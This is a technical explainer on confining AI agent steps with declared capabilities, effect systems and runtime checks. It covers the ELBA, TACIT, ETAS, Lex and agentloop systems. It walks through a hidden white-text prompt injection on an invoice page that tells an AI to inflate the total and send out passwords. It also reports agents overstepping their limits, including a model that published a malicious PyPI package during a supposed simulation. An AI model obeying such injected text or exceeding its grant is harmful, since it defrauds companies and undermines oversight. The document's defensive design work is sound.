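# Limiting what an AI agent's step can touch: declared capabilities for model and network calls

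## Steps, effects and permissions: the background

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, searching a database or sending a message. Declared capabilities are one way to limit those actions. A developer states in advance which operations a piece of the agent's work may request. The trusted program that runs the agent grants permissions only for those operations, and a request for anything else fails. The method draws on capability security, which comes from operating systems, and on effect systems, which come from programming languages. Both are decades older than language models. Agents add the risk that a stranger can change which actions the software chooses by writing text for it to read.

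### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the runtime, carries out actions in a loop. The runtime sends the model the user's request along with descriptions of the available tools, which are named operations with stated inputs. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool request in a format the runtime can parse. If it requests a tool, the runtime performs the operation, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the loop as an interleaving of model reasoning, tool calls and observation of intermediate results. These results can introduce problems because the model reads whatever the last call returned before it picks the next one.

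In a common variant, the model writes a short program instead of requesting one tool at a time. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*: a single program can combine several tools and the logic connecting them, it uses less text, and reviewers can more easily see how the agent used its tools.

A model-driven step is one unit of an agent's work, whether the model picks the actions one by one or writes code that picks them. A step can request actions on the outside world, but only the runtime can perform them, so the runtime can reject a request.

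### What counts as an effect

Much of what a step does needs no permission because it changes nothing outside the step. For example, sorting the same list of invoices by date always gives the same result, and nobody outside the step could tell whether it sorted the list a thousand times or not at all. Zhou and colleagues let their agents do any amount of such computation and control only effects, which they define as interactions with external state. In the broad sense that matters for a runtime, an effect is anything a step does beyond computing a value.

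A fetch call, a network request that usually travels over HTTP, is an effect. The server that receives it may log it or change a record, and may answer the same request differently later. A completion call, which asks a language model to respond to a prompt, is also an effect, though it looks more like a computation that turns text into text. It often sends the prompt to another company's machines, it costs money, and the same prompt can bring back a different answer the next time.

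Some researchers do not count a model's completion as an effect. In ELBA, a Haskell system built by Zhou and colleagues, a call that queries the model can have the type of a plain integer, so the type does not show that a query took place. Odersky and colleagues give their auxiliary model a signature from text to text, with no permissions, and rely on the infrastructure to guarantee that the service does not carry one input over into later queries. This suits their design, because the model that handles classified documents runs locally, inside the trusted part of the system. A runtime that sends prompts to someone else's servers can't assume this, and each completion it requests also discloses the prompt to whoever runs those servers.

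*Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) proposed languages in which every expression has both a type, which describes the values it may return, and an effect, which describes the side effects it may have. An effect system is a set of rules for working out these effects. For example, a function that only sorts rows has no effect, but one that fetches a page and then sorts its rows has the fetch effect, as does every function that calls it directly or indirectly. The outermost function's signature is therefore an upper bound on what all the code inside it may do, and a compiler can check that bound before the program runs. Code with the fetch effect may still never fetch. Recent languages write this information as an effect row or a capture set, which list what a piece of code may touch.

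### Ambient authority and capabilities

Most software never has to present a permission for what it does. A program that a user starts on an ordinary computer can open that user's files by naming them. The operating system checks who is running the program, but the program doesn't specify which right it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is the Unix call for opening a file, where the caller presents no credentials and the request either succeeds or fails. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if it deems the person in front of it worthy.

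Agents inherit this arrangement from the processes they run in. Odersky and colleagues note that coding agents often have access to a whole project directory, including any passwords and API keys in it. Zhou and colleagues describe a developer who wants an agent to compile a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer writes a library function that appends only such entries to the file. But if the agent writes its code in an ordinary interpreter, it can bypass that function and use the standard library's general file-writing function to add an entry it made up.

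Capabilities are the older alternative. *Early Capability Architectures* dates the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in the design of a hypothetical supervisor for a computer that ran many programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. The computation refers to an object by its capability's position in the list, so it cannot even request an object that has no entry there.

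*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes object capabilities, a way to limit what code can touch in a programming language. In this model, a reference to an object identifies the object, grants permission to use it and provides the means of using it. Ordinary systems separate these functions, but here they are inseparable. Code can't forge a reference. It must hold one from the start, create the object itself, receive the reference when the code is created, or get it in a message from something that already holds the reference and can already reach the code. The model represents the outside world as "devices", primitive objects on the boundary, and a program can affect the world only by sending a message to a device it can reach. A step without a reference to the network therefore can't send anything over it, whatever the step's code contains.

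The agent runtimes relevant here apply the same rule to a step. A step's declaration lists the effects it may request, either in a type signature or in a manifest (a separate settings file). The step's grant is the set of capabilities the runtime gives it for one run. The runtime may grant less than the step declares.

Capabilities were never meant to control access to plain data, which in Miller's phrase is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program that can work out a number needs no permission to have it, whether the number is 7 or someone's private key. Once a step has read a password, withholding capabilities can limit where the step sends it, but the step still has it.

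Papers on agents use "capability" in three ways. It can mean a permission to act, as it does for Miller. It can also mean what a model is able to do. Even in a paper about permissions, Odersky and colleagues write in their opening paragraph that reusable skills extend an agent's capabilities. In CaMeL, a 2025 defense against prompt injection, a capability is metadata attached to a value that records where the value came from and who may read it. The permission sense also varies. In the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, "capabilities" are a fixed set of flags, one of which grants the power to change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues point out that such a set is too coarse to express access to one particular file. From here on, "capability" means an unforgeable permission to perform a particular effect on a particular resource.

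### The confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of ambient authority going wrong. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler was stored in a system directory and kept a file of usage statistics there. To let the compiler update that file, the staff gave it a license to write files in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

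Each part had behaved correctly. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the user who had invoked it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Hardy's colleagues added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until stating them took fourteen logical operators. Capabilities offer a simpler solution. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler writes debugging output through that capability and statistics through its own. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

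Miller and colleagues generalize the story by defining a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. A model-driven step closely fits this description, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) uses Hardy's term for failures in agent frameworks.

The usual way to manipulate such a step is prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads steers the model as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched page as one sequence of text. The runtime can mark the source of each part, but the marks are also input, and nothing guarantees that the model will take them into account. Odersky and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the user's own prompt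 is hostile, from indirect injection, where the hostile text arrives in a file, a web page or the output of a tool. Hardy's user had to find an input field that accepted a file name, but an indirect injection can be placed in any text that the model will read.

### An invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to record what the company owes its suppliers. One step fetches a supplier's web page, asks a model to extract the invoice total, and posts the total to the company's internal ledger. The runtime permits the step to send GET requests (HTTP requests that ask for a page) to the supplier's host, make one completion call in which the model has no tools, and send one POST request (an HTTP request that submits data) to the ledger.

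The invoice on the page is for 1,840 euros. Somebody has also added white text on the white background, instructing any AI system that reads the page to give the total as 18,400 euros and to send the agent's configuration file, including passwords, to an external host.

With ambient authority, the outcome depends on the model. If the model follows the hidden line, it can open the file and make the connection, because the process it runs in has the right to do both. Under the grant, the step has no capability for the file or the other host, so the runtime refuses both requests however persuasive the line is. The completion has no tools, so it can only return text, however the model interprets the page.

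That text may still be "18,400". If so, the step posts 18,400 euros to the ledger, using a properly granted capability for the purpose the developer intended. Because the grant covers a single POST, the damage is limited to one wrong entry, but the runtime had no grounds for refusing it.

Capabilities solve Hardy's problem but not the one posed by the hidden line. In Hardy's case, a user exploited the compiler's authority by naming a file that the user had no right to. Whoever wrote the hidden line doesn't have to name anything, because the step was always going to write to the ledger and the line changes only what it writes there.

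For any step, we can ask both what it may touch and what may influence how it touches it. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in a type signature, where one part controls which operations the agent can perform and another controls which values can flow into them. Odersky and colleagues say that their system doesn't stop hostile content from influencing the agent, but does stop that influence from leading to actions the agent has no capability for. They also claim that any injection that does real harm must either send private data to an unauthorized destination or use a capability the agent wasn't granted. That seems too strong, because in the invoice case the company may overpay by 16,560 euros even though no private data leaks and the agent uses only capabilities it was granted.

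Miller's distinction between permission and authority helps to explain why. A program's permission covers what it may do to the things it can access directly, while its authority also includes the effects it can cause through others. In his example, Bob has no permission to write a system's password file, but Alice does, and she writes any text Bob requests to it. Bob therefore has authority to write the file, though no list of permissions shows it. Whoever controls the text of the supplier's page is like Bob, the step is like Alice, and the ledger is like the password file.

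Bob's authority depends on how Alice behaves, and Miller argues that reasoning about her program can often give a usefully tight limit on that authority. This is much harder when a language model takes Alice's place. It is then safer to use his more pessimistic calculation, which ignores behavior and considers only who can reach whom. By that calculation, anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to cause anything the grant permits. Ordinary code around the model can tighten this limit. If a program fixes the three operations before the page arrives, the hidden line can corrupt the total but can't add a request or change the ledger account. If the model chooses each operation after reading the page, the line can also influence which operations it chooses.

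A developer can read the grant before the step runs to see what the step may touch. The influences on the number in the POST depend on where it came from during the run, and a runtime can trace them only if it keeps a record, called a trust label, with the value.

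## Declaring what a step may do

The declaration for the invoice step lists three operations. If the developer put that list only in the model's prompt, the model could ignore it. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a sub-agent assigned a read-only review of code changes called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository's files didn't change, so anyone who checked only those would have thought the review was read-only. A declaration limits a step only if a program checks the step's code against it and refuses to run code that goes beyond it.

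### The subset rule

A checker, usually part of a compiler, makes this comparison before the code runs. Let D be the declared set of effects. In many languages, the programmer writes D as an effect row in the function's signature, next to the result type. The checker computes ε, the set of effects the function's body can request, and accepts the body only if ε ⊆ D, meaning every effect in ε is also in D.

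The checker builds ε from the parts of the body:

- Plain computation contributes nothing.
- A request for an operation contributes that operation.
- Two statements in sequence contribute the union of their sets.
- A conditional contributes the effects of its test and of both branches, because the checker can't know which branch will run.
- A call contributes the effects that the called function declares.

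Because of the rule for calls, the checker examines each function's body once, against that function's declaration, and relies on the declaration wherever other code calls the function. This also works for recursion, since a function that calls itself contributes the set it has already declared. A function passed as a value causes no effects until something calls it, so its type has to list its effects for the checker to count them at that call.

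In a simple notation, the invoice step looks like this:

```
fn fetch_page(url)   -> [get_supplier] Text
fn read_total(page)  -> [complete] Number

fn record_invoice(url) -> [get_supplier, complete, post_ledger] Done {
    page  = fetch_page(url)
    total = read_total(page)
    post_ledger(total)
}
```

The three lines of the body contribute {get_supplier}, {complete} and {post_ledger}. Their union equals D, so the checker accepts the function.

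Suppose that a programmer, or a model revising the code, wants to keep a copy of any page with a large total and adds a line before the POST:

```
    if total > 10000 { save_copy(page) }
```

The function `save_copy` declares `[write_file]`, so ε is now {get_supplier, complete, post_ledger, write_file}, which is not a subset of D. The checker rejects `record_invoice` with an error that names `write_file`, even if no invoice ever exceeds 10,000 euros. Anyone who wants the copy has to add `write_file` to the signature, where a reviewer can see it.

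Tan and colleagues prove, for a small core of their language, that every operation that reaches the outside world during a finite run belongs to ε. The proof assumes that the runtime mediates every such operation, so a library function that opened a network connection without reporting it would break the guarantee.

If a developer writes the step's body, the checker can run once, before deployment. If the model writes it during the run, perhaps after reading a hostile page, the checker has to examine each program before it runs. The page may still influence the program, but a program that exceeds D never starts. This works only if a failed check stops the code. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes in *A Language For Agents* that TypeScript code will often run even though it fails its type checks.

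Four recent systems apply the subset rule, or a close variant, to agents. None is a mature product. Lex is a small programming language whose runtime has reached version 0.9.5, and ELBA, TACIT and ETAS are research prototypes. The four systems differ mainly in what the declared set contains and who may write it.

### Tags in the signature

Lex follows the rule above almost exactly. Its agent library has four effects, which a programmer lists in square brackets before the return type. `llm_local` covers a completion from a local model, `llm_cloud` a completion from a cloud model, `a2a` a message to another agent, and `mcp` a tool call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

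The Lex runtime's tests include a function that declares `[llm_local]` but calls the cloud model. The checker rejects it with the error `EffectNotDeclared`, naming `llm_cloud`. It also rejects the reverse mistake, and a function that declares `[a2a]` but calls an MCP tool. A function that declares all four effects and uses each of them passes. Separate tags for local and cloud models are useful because the two calls send the prompt to different parties. A function that handles confidential contracts can declare only `llm_local`, and nobody can later add a cloud completion to it without changing its signature.

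A function's signature declares its effects, but the policy must grant them before the function can run. In another test, a function correctly declares `[llm_local]` and type-checks, but the runtime refuses the call because the policy allows no effects.

The tags are coarse. In these tests, the MCP server and tool names are ordinary text arguments, so `[mcp]` covers every tool on every server. If the company's ledger and bank were both available as MCP tools, a function allowed to write a ledger entry would have the same tag as one allowed to make a payment. Lex also provides little evidence yet about agents in use, because in version 0.9.5 only the MCP call connects to a real client. The other three operations are stubs that return a fixed reply.

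### A required type for a program the model writes

In ELBA, the model writes the body of a step, and the developer's surrounding code declares what the step may do. ELBA uses Haskell, whose types record effects. Any Haskell function that performs input or output has a result type wrapped in `IO`, and a program that uses such a function also has a type wrapped in `IO`.

The developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a set of definitions that the model may use. Where the call occurs determines the type its result must have. ELBA sends the prompt, the definitions and the required type to the model, which replies with a Haskell program. ELBA type-checks the program and, if the check fails, returns the compiler's error to the model, which tries again. Only a program that passes goes to the Haskell interpreter.

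Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a public web calculator. Its required type is `Int`, a plain integer, so D in the subset rule is empty. A malicious user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. Even if the model writes a program that does both, the delete command gives the whole program an `IO` type, which fails the check against `Int`.

Most agents need some effects, but `IO` would allow nearly all of them, so the developer defines a new effect type for each policy. For the bibliography agent that may add only entries from DBLP, Zhou and colleagues define `BibIO`, whose three operations search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. The standard library's `writeFile` has type `IO`, so it can't appear in a `BibIO` program. D is now the list of operations that the developer's library offers under that type. An invoice agent could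 have an `InvoiceIO` with three operations of its own.

The bibliography library also restricts which values can reach the file. Its append function accepts only entries wrapped in a type called `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can create one, because the library hides the constructor. The model's program can sort and filter these entries but can't invent one. An effect row alone would not stop the program from adding invented entries, because they need the same append operation as genuine ones. A hidden constructor would help less with the invoice. It could guarantee that the total came from the extraction function, but that function may have read the white text.

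The guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Zhou and colleagues prove this by treating the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs. They show that any property the language guarantees for the tool calls of every well-typed program of some type also holds for an agent of that type. Each `agent` call behaves exactly like an ordinary function that obtains a program from somewhere, type-checks it, and either evaluates it or reports failure. Replacing the `agent` calls with such functions gives an ordinary well-typed program with the same possible tool calls, so the property still holds. The model's programs may contain further `agent` calls, which the proof handles by induction on nesting depth. The theorem guarantees only what the chosen type already guaranteed, so it restricts an agent of type `IO` very little.

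The required type also helps the model do the task. The prompt "parse this" doesn't specify whether the model should produce a date, a timestamp or a duration. But if the next line of code sorts the results with a function that compares dates, Haskell infers that the answer must be a date, and ELBA sends that type to the model with the prompt.

### Permissions that end with a block

So far the members of D have been names of operations, but in TACIT, the Scala system built by Odersky and colleagues, they are particular objects. Scala's experimental capture checking gives each value a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value may hold. If `f` is a file that a program may write, a function that takes a string and writes it to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> Unit` holds no capabilities. A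 logger that stores `f` has `f` in its capture set, and so does any function that uses the logger. The subset rule applies here too, so code that allows a given capture set also accepts a value whose capture set is a subset of it.

A row with the effect `write_file` doesn't specify which file the code will write. A capture set containing `f` identifies the file, if the reader knows what `f` is.

Code in TACIT gets access to the network by opening a block over a list of hosts. The invoice step might read:

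```scala
val page = requestNetwork(Set("supplier.example")) {
  httpGet("https://supplier.example/invoice")
}
val total = chat("Give the invoice total: " + page)
requestNetwork(Set("ledger.internal")) {
  httpPost("https://ledger.internal/entries", total)
}
```

Inside each block, the program holds a network capability for the listed host, and the library checks each request against the list at run time. The text of the page can leave the first block because text holds no capability. If the program instead returned a function that would fetch the page later, that function would have the block's network capability in its capture set. The capability exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't refer to it, and the compiler rejects the program. The step therefore can't still hold the first block's network capability when it calls `chat`.

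The list of hosts is a weak limit because, in the library's published interface, the code that the agent submits supplies it. A model that has followed the hidden line on the invoice could write a program that opens a block over the attacker's host, and nothing in the signature of `requestNetwork` prevents this. The block makes the hosts easy to find and confines each permission to a few lines, but whoever maintains the library has to set the outer limit on hosts, for instance by adding a check on the list. The published network capability also doesn't separate GET from POST, so the first block above could send data to the supplier as well as read from it.

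All this depends on the compiler seeing every capability that a value holds, and ordinary Scala has features that hide them. A programmer can use a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as having some other type, to pass off a function that holds a network capability as one that holds none. With reflection, code can look up and call methods while it runs, and the compiler doesn't see which ones. TACIT compiles everything the agent submits in *safe mode*, which forbids such features. Odersky and colleagues list six restrictions:

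1. The code may not use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
2. It may not use the part of the library that switches off capability tracking.
3. It may not carry annotations that silence the compiler's checks.
4. It may not use reflection.
5. The compiler must track captures, changes to mutable data, and values that could be null.
6. The code may use global objects and functions only if these are safe themselves.

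The sixth restriction stops a program from skipping `requestNetwork` and using the platform's own networking functions. It also means that safe mode on its own permits almost no effects. The software company VirtusLab points out in an introduction to the feature that a safe program can't even print its result. Effects come from libraries that a person has reviewed and marked `@assumeSafe`, an annotation that tells the compiler to trust the code. Safe programs can't use the annotation, since otherwise an agent could approve its own code. So far, safe mode exists only in Scala's nightly builds, which are test versions of the compiler.

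Haskell has the same problem because of `unsafePerformIO`, a function that performs input or output without this showing in its result type. The calculator's program could use it to delete files and still have type `Int`. ELBA can exclude the function by compiling the model's code in Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that a compiler flag turns on.

### What a dry run can hide

Developers usually want to test an agent on simulated systems before using it on real ones. In languages with effect rows, they can do this with a *handler*, code that intercepts a request and answers it in place of the external system. A test handler for the invoice step could catch each POST to the ledger and reply that the entry has gone through.

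Handlers change the effect row. If a body has effects ε, and a handler intercepts the operations in H and causes effects ε_h, the handled code has effects (ε \ H) ∪ ε_h. This row correctly lists the effects that can still escape, but it omits the intercepted requests, and a developer may want to know that the code made them.

ETAS, Tan and colleagues' language for agents, keeps two records for this reason. One is the ordinary row of effects that can escape. The other is a *request summary*, which covers, in order, every operation the code may request, including those a handler intercepts. Developers write rules about requests, called trace specs, and the compiler checks the summary against them.

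The paper's example is an agent that reviews a code repository. The agent may read source files and propose a patch, and a separate function applies the patch after asking a human for approval. A handler named `DryRun` intercepts the operation that applies the patch and leaves the files unchanged. The reviewing agent's row permits only reading. If someone adds a line to this agent that applies a patch, wrapped in `DryRun`, the handler removes the write from the row, so the change passes the subset rule. But the reviewer's trace spec allows only model inference and reading, and the summary still contains the write, so the compiler rejects the program.

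Ordinary effect rows cause no harm in this example, since no file changes, and if somebody later removes the handler, the write returns to the row and the check fails. But the rehearsal gives no warning of what the agent will request in production, although finding that out is often its purpose. A supposed simulation can also have real effects. Tan and colleagues cite an evaluation reported by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 had information that it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the package affected outside users. A rule against publish requests would have applied whether the environment was simulated or real, if someone had written one and if every request had gone through the runtime.

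Rows also don't record order, which some policies depend on. A function that asks for approval and then writes has the same row as one that writes first and asks afterwards. In ETAS the developer writes `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`, which requires an approval request before the first write. The compiler turns this rule into a description of the permitted sequences, which are the empty sequence and any sequence of approval requests and writes that starts with an approval request. The summary of the function that applies patches contains two sequences, an approval request alone (if the human says no) and an approval request followed by a write. Both are permitted, even if cut off partway, so the compiler accepts the function. It rejects a version that writes before asking. If some paths through a function obey the rule and others may not, the compiler accepts the function but keeps a monitor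 that checks approval requests and writes at run time.

The rule covers the approval request but not the human's answer. g followed by w satisfies it even if the human refused, and one request is enough for any number of later writes. In the example, an ordinary `if` tests the answer before the write. Someone could delete that `if` without violating the ordering rule, and the runtime would then have to check that the human consented to the particular patch.

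In ETAS, asking a model for a response (inference) is a declared operation like any other, so it can be forbidden or allowed only after something else has happened. In the published example, inference appears in the reviewer's trace spec but not in its effect row, presumably because compiler-generated code around each agent handles the request.

The evidence that the compiler does all this correctly is modest and comes from cases chosen to exercise its checks. Tan and colleagues gave it six short test programs, and it accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate violations. They also wrote a coding agent in ETAS and used ten scenarios to test the part that chooses which files to read, with scripted replies in place of a live model. All ten ended as expected, six of them in a refusal. Handlers answered the agent's requests for completions, file reads and searches, so the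 console was the only outside service it still needed, but the summary still listed all three kinds of request.

### The price of declaring

The line that saved a copy of the invoice page would require `write_file` in the signature of `record_invoice` and of every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher describes experimenting with a way to avoid adding these declarations by hand. If a function uses the clock without declaring it, the tools issue a warning, and the code formatter adds the missing marker to the function and its callers. He wanted to make testing easier, because a model can see from the markers which things a test has to replace with fixed values.

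Tools can maintain the inner signatures, but someone has to set the outermost one where neither the tools nor the model can edit it. If a formatter could add `write_file` to the outermost signature, it would enlarge D to fit any ε, and the security check would never fail. ELBA prevents this by taking the required type from code that exists before the model writes anything. ETAS keeps the effect bound and the trace specs fixed while an automated process rewrites an agent's prompts and code.

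Models seem to handle the annotations well enough. In ELBA's tests, an `agent` call needed 0.1 retries on average and never more than three, and Zhou and colleagues report that 0.26 percent of runs failed because the model kept producing programs that didn't type-check. In one set of TACIT's tests, between 0.3 and 8 percent of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the task. Many of the recurring errors were unrelated to capabilities, such as writing a dollar sign incorrectly inside a Scala string. People have to do more of the work, because somebody who understands capture checking has to write the reusable part of the library. Odersky and colleagues put that part at about 1,000 lines of Scala, with a few hundred more for each new area of use.

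A checker can't detect when a declaration is wider than it needs to be. If D contained every effect in the language, every program would pass. Some defaults make declarations wider. In ETAS, for example, a function specification that omits the effect bound allows every operation. The subset rule also encourages wider declarations, because the checker counts branches that never run and so rejects some harmless code. The quickest way to get such code accepted is to add the effect to D.

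Code the compiler trusts can also undermine the declaration. If a library marked `@assumeSafe` has a flaw, every program that uses it inherits the flaw, and the compiler will not detect it. External programs are a larger gap. Code in TACIT can request permission to run commands from a list, and once a command starts, Scala's types cannot restrict what it does. Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting the list to specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. One of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, Scala's build tool, which executes build files that are Scala programs. An agent with permission to edit those files and run `sbt` could add a network request to the build, and the request would run outside safe mode.

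## Enforcing the limit while the step runs

A compiler can verify that the invoice step requests only three kinds of operation, but it can't check the amount in the POST because the amount doesn't exist until the step runs. The runtime therefore checks each request again when the step makes it, and this is the only check on code that no compiler has examined.

### From request to result

A runtime can refuse an action only if the step has to request it. In pig, a small agent library, the core therefore determines what should happen next but does no input or output itself. The module *pig/agent/effect* defines two effects, which cover the whole agent loop. `CallProvider` contains messages and tool definitions for a language model, and `ExecuteTools` contains a list of tool calls. The core requests an effect by returning one of these values, and the runtime carries out the operation and passes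 the results back.

A request is only data until the runtime acts on it, so the runtime can refuse it by doing nothing. But `ExecuteTools` covers both reading a page and paying a bill, so it is too coarse to serve as a permission. The runtime has to check the name and arguments of each tool in the request.

For ETAS, Tan and colleagues specify the checks in detail. Suppose the invoice step requests a POST of 1,840 euros to the ledger:

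1. The runtime compares the request with every ordering rule in force, such as a rule that an approval request must come before a write. If the request breaks a rule, the runtime records a denial and stops the program.
2. The runtime looks for a handler that the program has installed for this operation. If there is one, it answers the request, which never reaches the ledger.
3. If there is no handler, the runtime checks that the operation is among the declared effects.
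4. The runtime checks the grant, taking into account the actual arguments and everything that has happened so far in the run. Here it can require, for example, that a human has approved this particular entry.
5. The host, the part of the runtime connected to outside services, performs the operation and returns the result or reports a failure.

If the compiler has proved that the program obeys an ordering rule, the runtime may skip checking that rule, but it always checks the declared effects and the grant before the host acts.

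The runtime also keeps a log that it can only add to. The log has separate entries for requests that passed the ordering rules, requests a handler answered, operations the host performed, and denials or failures. If the hidden line on the invoice led the step to request an external host, the log would show the request followed by a denial. That would alert the company to the attack even though nothing had leaked.

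In ETAS's formal model, a failed operation has not taken place, but over a network, an operation logged as failed may have taken place. If the connection drops after the ledger has stored the invoice, the log still shows a failure, and a step that retries could record the invoice twice.

Completion calls follow the same path, and the model's answer comes back as data. ETAS checks that the answer has the expected structure. If the answer proposes a tool call, compiler-generated code around the agent checks the tool's name against a list and validates the arguments. The code issues a new request only if both pass, and that request goes through the checks from the beginning.

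ETAS stops the program after a denial. A runtime could instead return the refusal to the model, so that the model could correct an honest mistake such as a misspelled host. But a model following an injected instruction could use the refusals to infer what the policy allows. Stopping prevents this, but it also lets anyone who can provoke a forbidden request interrupt the company's invoicing.

These checks work only if the step has no other way to reach the outside world. Security engineers call this requirement *complete mediation*: every effect must pass through the check. *agentloop* (2026), a Go library in which the model writes a short JavaScript program on each turn, works toward this by limiting the functions available to that program. JavaScript has no built-in networking functions, and browsers and servers normally supply them. agentloop runs the program in an interpreter called goja,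 where the developer chooses in Go code which functions to supply. The standard set includes `fetch` for network requests and `ai` for completion calls.

The developer can limit the program in two ways. An allowlist determines which bundles of functions agentloop loads, so `fetch` may be unavailable. A policy checker then examines individual calls to functions with side effects. If the developer supplies no policy, the default denies side effects and blocks fetches to private-network addresses. For example, sending email and reading a stored secret fail until the developer allows them by name.

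The allowlist has the opposite default, so every bundle loads if there is no list. A developer who changes neither setting therefore depends entirely on the policy checker, which offers no protection if the developer chooses the `AllowAll` policy.

The default policy would probably block the invoice step's last operation, because a company's internal ledger usually has a private address. The developer would need a policy that allows access to the ledger but not to the rest of the private network.

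agentloop can also generate functions from an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of a web service. One document may add hundreds of functions, but all of them send their requests through the same internal function as `fetch`, so the policy checker covers them too. Resource use has looser limits. By default a run ends after 20 turns or five minutes, but the library sets no quota for memory and no ceiling on what a run may spend on completions.

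### Handlers, tests and replay

When a step requests an effect that has a handler, the runtime pauses the step and passes the handler the request's arguments and the *continuation*, which is the part of the step still to run. The handler can either resume the continuation with an answer or end the block with its own result. The test handler for the ledger, for example, resumes the step. ETAS allows a handler to resume a continuation at most once, because otherwise the rest of the step could run twice.

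Because the handler determines what a request does, the same step can run in several settings. Wang (2025), in *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-Integrated Scripts*, demonstrates this with a Python script that asks a model for a list of research topics and then for a description of each. The workflow function stays the same while the handlers change. One set of handlers makes the completion calls one after another, which suits development. Another overlaps the calls, which saves time in deployment. A third answers them from the recorded trace of an earlier run. Wang reports that switching to overlapping calls made another program, which searches for solutions to a number puzzle, about ten times faster.

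Replay is especially useful for testing a security policy. A developer could record a run in which the invoice page contains the hidden line and the model answers "18,400", then replay it under a stricter grant. Any change in the outcome must come from the grant, because the page and the completion are the same. With a live model, the answer might also have changed, and the developer couldn't tell which change mattered. But a recording only covers the requests it contains, so rewording the prompt may make it useless. It also tests only one version of the attack and doesn't show how the model would respond to another.

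Programs that simulate effects through scattered options can behave unexpectedly. Tan and colleagues cite a report from a user of the coding tool aider who wanted to review a patch before applying it. The option to show the changes modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. With a handler, the developer can replace only the operation that writes the patch and leave the code that creates it unchanged.

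Handlers don't enforce a limit by themselves. In ordinary Python, a script can import a networking library and make the request directly, so Wang's handlers help with testing but can't confine hostile code. ETAS adds the guarantee that a handler can't grant access. Tan and colleagues prove that any outside operation requested by the code inside a handler must pass the same checks as any other request.

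### Passing on part of a grant

An agent often divides its work among sub-agents. If a sub-agent could do more than the agent that started it, a step could get around any limit by delegating whatever it was forbidden to do. The runtime therefore has to ensure that the capabilities granted to a sub-agent are a subset of those granted to its parent (G_child ⊆ G_parent).

A parent agent's limits don't always carry over to its sub-agents. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an open-source agent, in which the parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran them without sending the parent's client an approval request. In ETAS, a called function must follow its caller's ordering rules as well as its own until it returns, so a parent's rule that approval must come before a write also covers writes by an agent it calls.

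In ELBA, the type system applies an agent's limit to any sub-agent it calls. The bibliography agent can search DBLP, fetch the first result, put it in a new prompt and call `agent` again. This second call occurs inside a `BibIO` program, so Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must also have type `BibIO`. The parent can specify a narrower type, such as plain text, which rules out all effects. If it specifies `IO`, its own program fails the type check. These recursive calls also give ELBA the usual agent loop, since each call can choose its actions based on what the last one found. A configured depth limit stops agents from starting further agents indefinitely.

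The type `BibIO` limits which operations a sub-agent may use. To limit which files it may touch, Zhou and colleagues use another effect type, `RIO`, whose file operations accept only values of type `Path`. Each `Path` is an unforgeable token for one directory and everything below it:

```haskell
saveCopy :: Path -> RIO ()
saveCopy project = do
  page <- readRIO (project // "invoice.html")
  writeRIO (project // "invoice-copy.html") page
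```

The function receives a token for the directory `project`, and the operator `//` narrows it to a single file. A program can't replace the token with the text `"/etc/passwd"`, because `readRIO` requires a `Path` and the type checker rejects a string.

As with `Trusted`, the library hides the constructor, so a program can get new tokens only by narrowing ones it already has. A parent could pass on a token for `project // "invoices"` without giving access to the rest of the project.

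The type checker can't determine where a path leads on disk, because a name like `"invoices/latest"` might be a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. The `//` operator therefore follows such links at run time and rejects any result outside the original directory. A library that checks only when `//` runs must also prevent other processes from replacing a directory with a link between that check and the file operation.

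Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions limits what it can do, but not how its output influences the parent agent. Even a sub-agent with no permissions could return a false invoice total to a parent that is allowed to write to the ledger.

### Credentials the step never holds

Many services require a password or an access token with each request. A step that has the token as text can send it to any host it may contact, so it is safer for the runtime to keep the token and add it to the request. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language for agents that does this with identity handles.

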